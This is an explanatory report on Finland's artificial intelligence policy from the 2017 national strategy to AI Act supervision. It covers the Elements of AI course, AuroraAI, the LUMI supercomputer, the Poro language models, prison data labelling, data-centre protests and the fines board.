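# Artificial intelligence policy in Finland from the 2017 national strategy to supervision under the EU AI Act

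## What did Finland's 2017 AI strategy promise, and what came of it?

Finland is a member of the European Union with about 5.5 million people. Its best-known company, Nokia, was the world's largest maker of mobile phones in the 2000s, but lost that market to Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android, and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. Finland's small home market makes it dependent on exports, so its governments have been looking for the next technology that Finnish industry could sell or use. In 2017 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment chose artificial intelligence and began one of the world's first national AI strategies.

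No single ministry runs AI policy in Finland. Each ministry is responsible for AI in its own field, according to a memo by the government's Digital Office, a unit that the ministries share (Valtioneuvosto, 2025). The Ministry of Economic Affairs handles industrial policy and the EU AI Act. The Ministry of Finance handles AI in public administration, the Ministry of Transport and Communications handles data rules and networks, and the Ministry of Education and Culture handles skills and research. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for rules on automated decisions, and the Ministry for Foreign Affairs is responsible for technology diplomacy.

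### The strategy of 2017

In May 2017 Mika Lintilä, then minister of economic affairs, appointed a steering group and asked it how Finland could become a leading country in applying AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. Six of its ten members came from business, two were civil servants, one was a professor and one headed the state research institute VTT. Under them, three sub-groups covered skills and innovation, data, and the future of work. In all, 64 experts took part, and many more came to workshops. The group described its method as a "network of networks", in which members brought in their contacts in companies, universities and agencies and left them to run their own projects. The general public had a much smaller part, with 46 answers to an open online survey.

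The Ministry of Economic Affairs published the resulting strategy, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 October 2017. Some sources date it to December because the English edition came out on 18 December.

The steering group aimed at applying AI rather than building the most advanced systems, mostly because of Finland's size. By its figures, the United States attracted about 66% of the world's AI investment in 2016 and China 17%. The group took it as obvious that most inventions would happen outside Finland, so it wanted Finland to use them early. Finland already had industries that could benefit, since its makers of forestry machines, mining machines and cargo cranes had collected large amounts of data through their maintenance services. It also had unusually complete health records and a well-educated population that liked technology. The group added that application alone would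 not be enough, because a country without good researchers of its own would struggle to access other people's results.

Consultants' forecasts supported the choice. Accenture and Frontier Economics had ranked Finland second among 11 developed countries for the growth that AI could bring. McKinsey's scenarios for Finland put yearly growth until 2030 at 0.8% if companies adopted AI late and used it to trim existing work, and at 3% if they adopted it early and created new business. Net employment would fall by 0.5% in the slow scenario and rise by up to 5% in the fast one. These numbers are somewhat doubtful because the Finnish figures came from an unpublished appendix, and the steering group quoted the low growth figure for GDP but the high one for GDP per person.

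The strategy had eight key actions. The table lists the main proposals alongside the results that the Ministry of Economic Affairs gave in the programme's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019).

| Key action | Proposal in 2017 | Result reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies more competitive | Business-led networks ("ecosystems"), vouchers for small trials | 15 ecosystems, with people from over 100 organisations |
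| Use data in all sectors | Clearer law on sharing data; more control for citizens over data about them | A policy report to parliament; a bill on reusing health and social data |
| Speed up adoption | An "accelerator" for 10–15 companies, starting in early 2018 | Accelerator opened in August 2018; seven companies in the first group |
| Secure expertise | A centre of excellence, a master's degree in AI, online courses | The research centre FCAI; the course Elements of AI; a degree still at the concept stage |
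| Invest boldly | A permanent €100 million rise in innovation funding from 2019 | A funding programme of up to €100 million over four years |
| Build the world's best public services | The "Aurora assistant", a network of service robots | A preliminary study and a trial network, AuroraAI |
| Find new forms of cooperation | A team of top experts directly under the prime minister | A forum for officials, companies and researchers, with about a dozen meetings |
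| Become a trendsetter | Influence on the EU's AI agenda | A leading role in the European Commission's expert group on AI |

Most rows show a real result, though often smaller or later than planned. Funding is the clearest example. If "permanent" meant every year, as the wording suggests, the steering group asked for about four times what the new programme could spend. The programme was still popular. In 2018 it put €34 million into 115 projects and was the largest programme at Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency. The agency could also lend €60 million to companies building digital platforms.

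It is harder to tell how much of this the strategy caused. The Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledged that its list included both actions the programme had started and actions already under way independently. The headline goal also had no numerical target. In 2017 the steering group promised indicators that would let anyone follow progress, but in 2019 it was still recommending that someone be put in charge of monitoring.

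The final report is more useful on what went wrong. Finnish business had split into a few forerunners and many companies taking their first steps with AI. Organisations ran many small AI experiments but had trouble turning them into working products. They could get the technology easily enough, but they lacked specialists, as well as managers who understood what AI could do for the business. Funders measure public hospitals by patient work, so the hours a doctor spends helping to develop software don't count. Procurement law may also require a hospital that has helped a company build a tool to put that tool out to tender and pay for it again.

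### The work report and AI 4.0

By 2019 the eight key actions had become eleven. The new ones dealt with ethics, security and changes in work, which the steering group had left as open questions in 2017. The sub-group on work published its report, *Work in the age of artificial intelligence*, on 20 June 2018. (The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* gives September, perhaps again because of a translation.) The sub-group estimated that about one million Finns, nearly a fifth of the population, would need new or better skills as occupations changed.

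The proposed answer was a learning account or voucher that every Finn of working age could spend on training. The European Commission said the account "will be created", but the Finnish final report of 2019 only recommended exploring whether it could be done. Two years later the account was still on a list of recommendations. Some smaller measures did go ahead. The government put €10 million into short courses in 2018, and the University of Helsinki opened its first-year computer science studies to anyone, free of charge, with a grant of €1.5 million.

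In November 2020 Lintilä, once again minister of economic affairs, appointed a second steering group under Jussi Herlin of the lift maker Kone. Its programme, AI 4.0, had a narrower focus on manufacturing, above all small and medium-sized firms, and was part of the government's plan for recovery from COVID-19. In the programme's first interim report, *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2021), the Ministry of Economic Affairs named three Finnish weaknesses: low digital investment, small firms that were slow to renew their business, and delays in strategic spending. These weaknesses were at odds with Finland's 2017 aim to lead in applying AI. The report describes the earlier recommendations as both widely implemented and mostly still relevant, but gives no figures for either claim.

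The programme ended with another plan, the final report *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2022), in which the ministry set out 11 measures for making Finland "a winner in twin transition" by 2030, meaning a simultaneous shift to digital and to low-carbon industry. By then AI was one of several technologies in the plan, alongside wireless networks, microelectronics, quantum technology and space. This time the ministry set numerical targets. Public and private research spending on these technologies was to grow by an average of 30% a year, and Finland was to climb from 13th place into the top five for talent in the Global AI Index, an international ranking.

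AI 4.0's targets run to 2030, so the programme can so far be judged only on whether its measures started. At least one did. The report called for a growth programme for the data economy, and by 2025 the Ministry of Economic Affairs was running one. Public services, citizens' skills and the effects of AI on society were among the goals of 2017 but barely figure in those of 2022.

### Elements of AI

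The best-known product of the period is Elements of AI, an online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. The 2017 strategy had called for every Finn, including the elderly, to have a basic understanding of AI, and it mentioned a course that the university planned for the following year. Later accounts name the university's partner as MinnaLearn, a learning company that grew out of Reaktor's education business.

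The course is free and requires no programming. Its six chapters cover what counts as AI, problem solving by search, probability, machine learning, neural networks and the effects of AI on society. In an early exercise, learners plan how a robot can row a fox, a chicken and a sack of feed across a river without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the feed. They write down every possible state and every allowed move, which is how a search program handles such a puzzle. In later exercises, they revise a probability when new evidence comes in. The course takes about 30 hours, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*.

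The first target was to teach the basics to one per cent of Finns, or about 55,000 people. The Ministry of Economic Affairs reported that more than 100,000 people took the course within a few months. That total does not separate Finns from foreigners, and an English version was available early on, so the number of Finns may have been much lower. In December 2019, while Finland held the EU presidency, the government offered the course to all member states for free. Local universities and companies then adapted it, and by 2023 it was available in 26 languages and had reached over one million people in 170 countries. Women made up 40% of participants, and more than a quarter of users were over 45, a group that computing courses often fail to reach. In Finland, 250 companies had used it to train staff.

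These figures measure how many people the course reached, not how much they learned. The University of Helsinki wrote that a million people "have learned the basics", but it did not report how many finished the course or any test of what they knew before and after. Free online courses normally lose most of the people who sign up. The course may well have taught many people a great deal, and it had a good reputation. In 2019 the course directory Class Central ranked it first among 1,167 computer science courses.

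The course was also designed before chatbots that write fluent text came into general use. Probability and search have not changed since then, but most people now encounter a different kind of AI at work.

### AuroraAI

The strategy's plan for public services, the Aurora assistant, was bolder. It started from a modest system that answered customers' phone calls to the Finnish Immigration Service in several languages. The steering group asked why the public sector should not have something like Apple's Siri. Every public body would get a software "servant", and the servants would work together so that a citizen could approach any one of them and get help from all.

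By September 2018, when the Ministry of Finance began a preliminary study, the assistant had become AuroraAI, a network organised around "life events". The ministry tested the idea on three: moving to a place of study, getting established in working life, and the wellbeing of parents and children when a family goes through a change such as divorce.

The ministry said that under AuroraAI, services would "seek their way to people". For example, a student moving to another city for university needs a flat, a new address in the population register, financial aid and a local health centre, and has to deal with each provider separately. Under the AuroraAI design, the city, state agencies, landlords and charities would connect their own software to a shared network. Once the student had told one service about the move, it could alert the others, and each would offer its services at the right moment.

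For this to work, the network needs a lot of data about the student. The planners spoke of a "snapshot" of a person's situation and wellbeing, which meant combining data that separate authorities hold for separate purposes. Data protection law calls it profiling when personal data is used to assess or predict someone's circumstances automatically. The planners expected the data to give citizens better services and to help the state remove "misuse and overuse" of them. A student may be glad to hear about cheap housing but much less glad if an agency uses the same snapshot to conclude that she is claiming too much. The planners drafted a code of ethics that stressed transparency and accountability, but such a code doesn't settle which use takes priority when the two conflict.

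Legal obstacles stopped the planners before ethical ones did. The preliminary study concluded that existing legislation on using, sharing and combining personal data was "very challenging", and that parliament could not pass a separate act for every useful public register. The planners wanted a "sandbox", a protected setting where they could try the network while lawmakers worked out general rules. They also gave up on a blockchain system for rewarding organisations that joined, because the network as a whole was too complex for it.

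When the study closed in February 2019, AuroraAI consisted of a first trial version of the network, the draft code, a coaching programme for managers and a plan for 2019–2023. The project had received one million euros in 2018. The steering group recommended that the next government continue it, and in 2021 the AI 4.0 group still listed AuroraAI among the recommendations it had inherited. By September 2025, AuroraAI was not among the government AI strategies, working groups and networks that the Digital Office reviewed for Valtioneuvosto. The Ministry of Finance had turned to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, and to guidelines and shared trials for civil servants who use it. This is a far more modest aim than identifying citizens' needs before they apply, and probably a more achievable one.

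### Finland's position since

Finland no longer has a separate AI strategy. The main document is the "digital compass", a plan for digitalisation up to 2030, and the government intended to give AI a larger place in a 2026 update.

Critics think this is too little. In spring 2025 Timo Savolainen, an AI strategist and author, published a paper that called the national strategy outdated and demanded that the government make decisions that spring. Jarno Limnéll, a member of parliament for the National Coalition Party, supported the paper and argued that Finland must keep control of its data and algorithms. In *Suomi uhkaa pudota tekoälykehityksen vauhdista* ("Finland risks falling behind in AI development"), the newspaper Suomenmaa reported from the paper that Finland had fallen to 15th place in an international comparison and that only 6% of Finns used AI daily.

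Both figures are weak evidence, since the article names neither the ranking nor the survey. Still, 6% is far short of the 2017 vision, in which AI was to be an active part of every Finn's daily life within five years. Some of the gap depends on what people count as using AI. A person whose bank screens payments for fraud, or whose phone picks a route through traffic, relies on AI every day and may not count it. Companies looked better on the measure that the AI 4.0 group chose to follow. In 2021 Finland ranked third for the use of AI in enterprises in the European Commission's digital index. That was before generative AI spread, so the ranking does not show whether Finnish firms have kept their place. *Finland drives AI growth amid low take-up concerns*, published by Computer Weekly in June 2026, reported on a survey that again raised the worry about low take-up.

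The government has been discussing who should coordinate AI policy. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo held a round table on AI in June 2025, after which the Digital Office was asked to compare Finland with other countries and propose a coordination model. In its September memo, the Digital Office judged the existing structures basically sound and responsibilities fairly clear, but complained about a lack of resources. Ministries had fitted AI work into their existing budgets, apart from one temporary coordination project of two person-years, while EU rules and international negotiations took up more and more of their time.

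Spain gave its first AI strategy €600 million over four years, and Singapore set aside about €1 billion after updating its own in 2023. In Finland, the Digital Office counted more than 60 AI projects and trials in central government but had no complete estimate of their cost. It also thought the government could avoid duplicating trials and put more of them into use. The steering group had found something similar among companies in 2019.

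The Digital Office proposed a national AI adviser, to serve from January 2026 until the end of the government's term in March 2027. The adviser would help update the digital compass, follow technical developments, including the prospect of AI with general human-level abilities, and represent Finland abroad where ministries agreed. The post would have no power over the ministries and no budget. The 2017 steering group had wanted a team under the prime minister, with powers and resources. The Digital Office acknowledged in the government memo that one person could have only a limited effect.

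## What research and computing power does Finland have for AI?

The 2017 strategy called for a centre of excellence in AI research, and the resulting centre, FCAI, is still the largest of its kind in Finland. Its researchers at Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT work mainly on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

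FCAI is strongest in probabilistic modelling, which produces an estimate of uncertainty along with each answer. If a hospital has records of only 200 patients with a rare disease, an ordinary neural network may fit chance patterns in them and still give a confident prediction. A probabilistic model can combine the records with what doctors already know, and it gives a wide range when there is little data. When FCAI announced its second term of state funding, it described its aim as trustworthy, understandable and data-efficient AI, and added a focus on "virtual laboratories", computational environments in which AI tools help researchers in other fields.

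### Flagship funding

The state supports FCAI as a "flagship", a status that the Research Council of Finland (the Academy of Finland until 2023) gives to large research groups that also work with companies and public bodies. The funding lasts eight years, with a review partway through. When the Research Council reviewed four other flagships, an international panel interviewed their representatives and read a progress report, a stakeholder survey and a new plan.

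FCAI was to receive a maximum of just over €11 million for its second term, which ends in December 2026. That is a small part of its overall budget, which FCAI put at about €250 million without saying how many years this covered. The University of Helsinki notes that flagships also get money from the EU, companies and their host organisations.

FCAI had to compete again to keep its flagship status. *New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026* (2025) describes the Research Council's plan for a single competition in which expiring flagships and newcomers would have an equal chance. *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call* (2026) reports that the council set aside €60 million for the first four years. In November 2026, the council announced six winners, with AI expertise among their topics (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). Split evenly, the €60 million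 would give each about €10 million for four years, close to what FCAI had before.

The winning AI research flagship is FCAI-X, the successor to FCAI. Aalto University coordinates FCAI-X, which is meant to develop new AI methods, according to Aalto-yliopisto's *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026).

The ELLIS Institute Finland belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that tries to keep leading AI researchers in Europe. The institute opened officially in November 2025 on Aalto's campus in Otaniemi, west of Helsinki, and recruited ten principal investigators in its first year, as FCAI (2025) reported. Samuel Kaski directs both the institute and FCAI. A separate doctoral programme in AI has 100 students at ten universities.

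Kaski cited the growing community as evidence that world-class research is feasible in Finland. Finnish researchers had more than two dozen papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and its European offshoot. That is respectable for a country of Finland's size, although NeurIPS alone accepts several thousand papers a year.

### LUMI

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of processors working together for weeks, and few universities can afford that alone. Finland shares a supercomputer, LUMI, with other European countries. LUMI is in Kajaani, in a paper mill that the forestry company UPM closed in 2008. A visitor from the trade magazine DCD described the data centre as a separate building inside the old mill hall.

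The LUMI supercomputer is at a paper mill site in Kajaani, which suits it because paper mills also need a great deal of electricity. The site already had transformers for 230 megawatts (MW) and three hydropower plants on the river, according to slides by CSC (2024). LUMI draws about 7 MW. The power supply had failed only once in 38 years, for two minutes, and northern air can cool the machine all year, according to a LUMI presentation. Cooling and other overheads add only about 3% to the electricity the computers use. Kajaani had also housed Finland's national supercomputers for over ten years, and it scored 98 out of 100 when assessors compared possible sites, CSC reports.

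LUMI's waste heat goes into Kajaani's district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings. About 90% of Finnish apartment blocks are connected to district heating, according to Robertsen. In 2020 the LUMI project expected to supply 20% of the city's district heat. In 2025 LUMI delivered 34,100 megawatt-hours, or about 10% of the city's need, according to LUMI's *AI and environmental sustainability hand in hand*.

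LUMI belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. Eleven countries host it, and CSC operates it. The Finnish state owns 70% of CSC, and Finnish higher education institutions own the rest. Investment in the project was around €200 million, half from the EU and half from the countries, as HPCwire reported in *CSC LUMI supercomputer waste heat will help meet district heating needs* (2020).

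LUMI's computing time is divided among its funders. EuroHPC controls half and gives it to European researchers after peer review of their proposals. The host countries divide the other half based on what each paid, and each allocates its share under its own rules, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. CSC's *LUMI* states that companies can use up to a fifth of EuroHPC's half and up to a fifth of Finland's share.

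LUMI can do about 380 quadrillion calculations a second (380 petaflops), which made it the third fastest computer in the world when it started. By June 2026 it ranked 11th and had supported more than 4,600 projects, according to LUMI (2026). AI accounted for over half of the computing used by late 2025, according to LUMI (2025). The rest goes to work such as climate models and drug development.

### The LUMI AI Factory

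Since April 2025 the LUMI AI Factory, one of 19 such centres in the EU, has offered computing time and expert help to start-ups and smaller companies. It runs on the existing LUMI for now. On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract with the French manufacturer Bull for a new machine, LUMI-AI. It will cost €387.8 million including maintenance. EuroHPC will pay half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will pay the rest. Norway's share is €20.4 million, which will buy it more computing power than its own most powerful supercomputer has, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026).

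LUMI-AI should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but only about twice its capacity for conventional scientific computing, according to the LUMI project. Simulations need very precise numbers, while AI training can use less precise ones, and chip makers have concentrated on making low-precision arithmetic faster. A company training a language model will therefore gain far more from the new machine than a climate researcher running simulations.

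The schedule for replacing LUMI is fairly tight. LUMI is planned to run from 2021 to 2027, and its successor is due in the second half of 2027. The new data centre in Kajaani will start operating late that year, according to *LUMI AI Factory data center construction progresses in Kajaani* (Björkman, 2026). European demand for AI computing already exceeds what EuroHPC can offer, as Reuters reported in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, so a gap between the two machines would worsen the shortage.

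### Poro and Viking

The clearest example of what LUMI made possible is a family of Finnish language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. A common rule of thumb from 2022 is that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. By that rule, a model with 34 billion parameters needs 680 billion tokens. Researchers at the University of Turku could collect only about 30 to 40 billion tokens of Finnish text, enough for a model with about two billion parameters.

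Finnish grammar makes the problem harder. The single word *talossanikin* means "in my house, too", and most nouns have a great many such forms, so any particular form is rare.

One way around the shortage is to train a model on the same text several times. The Turku group trained its 2023 FinGPT models on about eight passes through its Finnish collection. The largest model trained only on Finnish, with 13 billion parameters, did worse on the group's tests than the one with 8 billion, probably because it had started to memorise the text. Other experiments, also run on LUMI, suggested that about four passes do little harm.

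For their next model, Poro (Finnish for reindeer), the Turku researchers worked with Silo AI, a Helsinki company. They trained the 34-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using 512 AMD processors in LUMI. About an eighth of the tokens came from four passes through the Finnish text. Nearly all the rest were English and program code, with a small set of sentences in both Finnish and English. Much of what a model needs to learn, such as facts or the steps of an argument, is not tied to one language, so it can learn this from English. Code gives it practice with long, strictly ordered structures, and the translated sentences help it connect the two languages.

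*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, a 2024 paper by Risto Luukkonen and colleagues, reported that Poro clearly beat earlier open models on FIN-bench, a set of Finnish tasks that includes arithmetic, analogies and general knowledge. Poro also translated between Finnish and English better than open systems built for translation, and in English it roughly matched open models of similar size.

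These results show that the training method works, but not how much of the gain came from mixing languages. Poro was also much larger than the FinGPT models and was trained on over three times as many tokens. The foreign models it beat in Finnish had been trained on very little Finnish. A fairer test would be to train two models of the same size for the same time, one with the other languages and one without.

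Viking, which followed in 2024, extended the method to Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic, with models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. In the same year the American chip maker AMD bought Silo AI, founded in 2017, for about $665 million. The sale was a success for the young company and gave AMD a team that knew how to train large models on its chips, when most AI developers used Nvidia's. It also put Finland's best-known private AI laboratory, the kind of company the 2017 national strategy was meant to foster, under foreign ownership.

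Later models were built from existing ones. For Poro 2, in 2025, AMD's Silo AI and the Turku group took Meta's Llama 3.1 and continued its training with Finnish text. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, twice as many as the first Poro. This approach needs less text and computing time, both of which are scarce, than training a model from scratch, but it depends on a foreign company continuing to publish strong models. Finnish researchers are also part of OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in 2025 to build open models for all the EU's official languages.

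### Data labelling in prisons

Finnish text is scarce, and so are people willing to label it for low pay. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Companies working in English can hire workers around the world to do this cheaply online, but few people outside Finland can read Finnish.

Two Finnish companies have had prisoners label text for AI. Vainu, which builds a database of businesses, began in 2019 with prisons in Helsinki and Turku. Prisoners read short texts and answered questions about them, such as whether the word "apple" meant the company or the fruit. Vainu paid the prison service about what it would have paid on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and the prison service decided how much the prisoners received. Later Metroc, whose search engine helps construction firms find new building projects, had prisoners label texts about construction.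 Wired reported in 2023 that women at Hämeenlinna prison earned €1.54 an hour for this work.

The prison service defends the work as voluntary training for a digital working life. Prison jobs have traditionally involved metalwork, carpentry or laundry, and some prisoners can't or don't want to do heavy work. Labelling is safe and needs only a laptop. The pay was similar to that for other work in Finnish prisons.

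Critics see the work as cheap prison labour. Lilly Irani, a researcher who has studied online piecework, told The Verge in 2019 that enthusiasm about AI was helping to present an old form of exploitation as prison reform. The low wage is mostly an argument about prison work in general, since a prisoner sewing sheets earns about as little. The claim that the work provides training is weaker, because reading a paragraph and clicking an answer teaches few skills. A prisoner may gain some confidence with computers, but there is little labelling work to apply for after release. Companies went to prisons because hardly anyone in Finland does this job for a normal wage.

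### Commercial data centres

LUMI is small compared with the data centres that companies are building in Finland. Google bought a disused paper mill in Hamina, on the south-east coast, in 2009 and cools its servers there with seawater from the Gulf of Finland. About 400 people worked at the site in 2024. That year Google agreed to give its waste heat to the local energy company for free, and expected the heat to cover 80% of the yearly demand of Hamina's district heating network.

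Mäntsälä, a town north of Helsinki, has been heating homes with waste heat from a data centre for about a decade. The Russian company Yandex built the data centre, and Amsterdam-based Nebius took it over. Air warmed by the servers heats water, and heat pumps raise its temperature before it enters the town's pipes. The heat is enough for roughly 2,500 homes. In 2024 Nebius announced that it would expand the site from 25 to 75 MW, about ten times what LUMI uses.

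These sites increase the computing power located in Finland, but not necessarily the amount Finns can use. A Finnish university has a right to time on LUMI but has to buy time on Google's servers like any other customer. The benefits to the country therefore have to come from investment, jobs, waste heat and tax.

Tax has been the most disputed of these. Large data centres paid the industrial rate of electricity tax, 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, while households paid about 2.24 cents. For a 75 MW centre running at full power all year, the difference is about €14 million. In 2025 the government decided to move data centres to the higher rate.

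In September 2026 Google announced that it would spend €13 billion to enlarge its existing data centre in Finland and build two more, its largest investment in Europe so far. The Confederation of Finnish Industries puts the total for data centre projects planned or under construction in Finland at about €80 billion, a figure cited by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *欧洲多国爆发抗议，要求暂停数据中心建设* (2026) ("Protests in several European countries demand a halt to data centre construction"). That is more than a quarter of Finland's yearly GDP, but it includes early-stage plans, and some of them will probably never be built.

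Public opinion has turned more negative. At one Google site, builders cleared forest, stripped the topsoil and laid roads before the environmental assessment was finished. The company in charge of construction is now under criminal investigation, according to the same report.

On 7 November 2026 opponents of data centres marched in Helsinki from the railway station square to parliament, as part of a European campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centres. The organisers counted about 1,500 people and the police at most 1,300, the news agency STT reported in Kaleva's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026). About 500 more marched in Tampere and 150 in Oulu, by the organisers' count. Environmental groups including the climate movement Elokapina and Friends of the Earth led the protest, and a union of conscientious objectors also took part. "We have not been asked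 anything," said Sommer Ackerman of the nature organisation Luontoliitto.

The marchers wanted a freeze on new data centre projects until regulation catches up. They also called for national coordination of permits, a limit on the total number of data centres, heavy penalties for companies that damage the environment, and protection against electricity shortages and higher prices, according to *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026) in the left-wing party newspaper Tiedonantaja. Their complaints were mostly about land, electricity and who gets to decide. Other Finnish groups are concerned about the dangers of very advanced AI.

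Reusing waste heat addresses only some of these complaints. It is useful when a data centre is near a town with district heating, but much less so in summer or deep in a forest. Even in Mäntsälä, heating homes doesn't reduce the electricity the servers need. The demand for national coordination is harder to dismiss, because a municipality deciding on a site considers the jobs and property tax it would gain, while the strain on the power grid falls on the whole country. The government is preparing tighter rules for the industry but has not agreed to halt construction in the meantime.

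## Who supervises AI in Finland under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties it imposes depend on how much harm an AI system could do. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage the risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) generally have to be disclosed as AI. Most other software, such as a spam filter, has no special duties.

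A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety part of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its purpose may be on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, policing and credit scoring.

The Act applies directly in every member state, so Finland could not change these duties. It had to choose supervisors, name one of them as the single point of contact and set the penalties. National authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. The AI Office in Brussels supervises those for the whole EU, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

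### The Finnish law

The government sent its bill to parliament on 8 May 2025, as Aholainen (2025) reported in *EU AI Act*. The EU's deadline for naming supervisors was 2 August. The bill came too late for the spring timetable for urgent bills, according to the report of parliament's Commerce Committee, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi* (Talousvaliokunta, 2025). The committee moved the law's start date to 1 January 2026, when several related laws were also due to change. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national preparations, found that most member states were also behind schedule a week before the deadline.

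Parliament also changed the bill. Its Constitutional Law Committee found the rules on fines so complicated that it was unclear which maximum applied to which breach. The committee also disliked the government's plan to let each authority decide fines of up to €100,000, because practice could become uneven and a single official might end up deciding. The Commerce Committee therefore gave one board the power to decide all fines. It also wrote out the banned practices in full, where the bill had only referred to the EU text.

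President Alexander Stubb signed the Act on the Supervision of Certain AI Systems on 22 December 2025. The official text is *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta* (2025) in Suomen säädöskokoelma.

### Fifteen authorities, or fourteen

Finland did not create an AI agency. Eight existing authorities act as market surveillance authorities, mostly in fields close to their earlier work.

| Market surveillance authority | Main responsibilities under the Finnish act |
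|---|---|
| Data Protection Ombudsman | Biometrics, education, hiring and work, policing, migration, courts and elections; credit scoring outside the financial sector; all banned practices |
| Traficom | Radio equipment and pleasure boats; road traffic and digital infrastructure; most openness duties, including deepfakes |
| Finnish Supervisory Agency | Machinery and protective equipment at work; public benefits and services; emergency calls |
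| Tukes, the safety and chemicals agency | Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, toys and consumer machinery; water supply |
| Customs | Toys, as part of its existing toy safety work |
| Fimea, the medicines agency | Medical devices and diagnostic tests |
| Energy Authority | Electricity, heating and gas networks |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | Life and health insurance; credit scoring by financial firms; benefits from pension institutions and unemployment funds |

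A second group of eight bodies protects fundamental rights. *AI Act*, a tracker by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists the Data Protection Ombudsman again, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, the Ombudsman for Equality, the Consumer Ombudsman, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, the Chancellor of Justice, the Parliamentary Ombudsman and the occupational safety administration. Under the AI Act, these bodies can demand a high-risk system's documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't sufficient, they can ask a market surveillance authority to test the system.

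The two groups of eight authorities contain fourteen separate organisations, because the Data Protection Ombudsman and the Finnish Supervisory Agency each belong to both. The Ombudsman's office gave the total as fifteen in January 2026, according to MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU's AI Act takes effect* (2026), which is correct if only the Ombudsman is in both groups. But a reform of regional administration created the Finnish Supervisory Agency on the day the act came into force, and the agency is in both groups because it took over occupational safety. The reform also turned three of the ten market surveillance authorities in the government's bill into one, which left eight.

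None of these counts includes Åland, the self-governing Swedish-speaking islands, whose government has drafted its own law on AI supervision.

The Data Protection Ombudsman's third role is to assess whether high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, meet the requirements when the police or immigration authorities want to use them. Private testing bodies normally do such assessments. The Ombudsman also supervises the same systems once they are in use, so the office may later have to find fault with a system it approved. This arrangement comes from the AI Act itself.

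### What Traficom can do

As the single point of contact, Traficom coordinates the other authorities, gives them expert support, deals with EU bodies and foreign supervisors, and reports Finnish fines to the Commission. It has a right to the information it needs for these tasks, including confidential information.

Traficom's coordinating role does not let it give orders to other authorities. If Fimea and the Data Protection Ombudsman read the same article differently, Traficom can bring them together and offer an opinion, but it can't decide the matter or take over the case. It has ordinary supervisory powers only in its own fields.

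No supervisor, including Traficom, can impose a fine by itself. The authority that investigated the case proposes a fine to a board that works alongside Traficom, and the board can accept the proposal, raise or lower the sum, or refuse. Under the act, the board has nine members, all civil servants. Traficom appoints the chair, the Data Protection Ombudsman appoints the vice-chair, the Finnish Supervisory Agency appoints three members, and the other authorities appoint one each, except Customs, which appoints none. A tied vote goes in favour of the company.

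The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information to a supervisor. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €10 million that fails to label a deepfake therefore risks at most €300,000, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for the same breach. The board must consider how serious the breach was and can't fine anyone for a minor one.

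The board cannot fine the state, municipalities, the wellbeing services counties that run public health care, independent public institutions, or the Lutheran and Orthodox churches. The AI Act lets each country decide whether public bodies can be fined. Supervisors can still order a public body to correct a system, but they cannot impose fines, the strongest penalty, on most users of AI in policing, migration and benefits, because those users are nearly always public authorities.

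### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The technical standards for complying with the most demanding part of the AI Act were not ready in time, and in July 2026 the EU postponed that part by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

High-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they are already in use before the rules start, according to Teknologiateollisuus (2026), the technology industry's association. An agency that puts such a system into use in autumn 2027 therefore has almost three years longer to comply than one that waits until the new year.

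From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Data Protection Ombudsman supervises all practices that the AI Act bans, so it will automatically supervise these too. But the Finnish act's section on fines covers only the practices that parliament listed in 2025. Unless parliament amends the list, the Ombudsman can apparently order a company to stop the newly banned practices but cannot seek a fine under that section.

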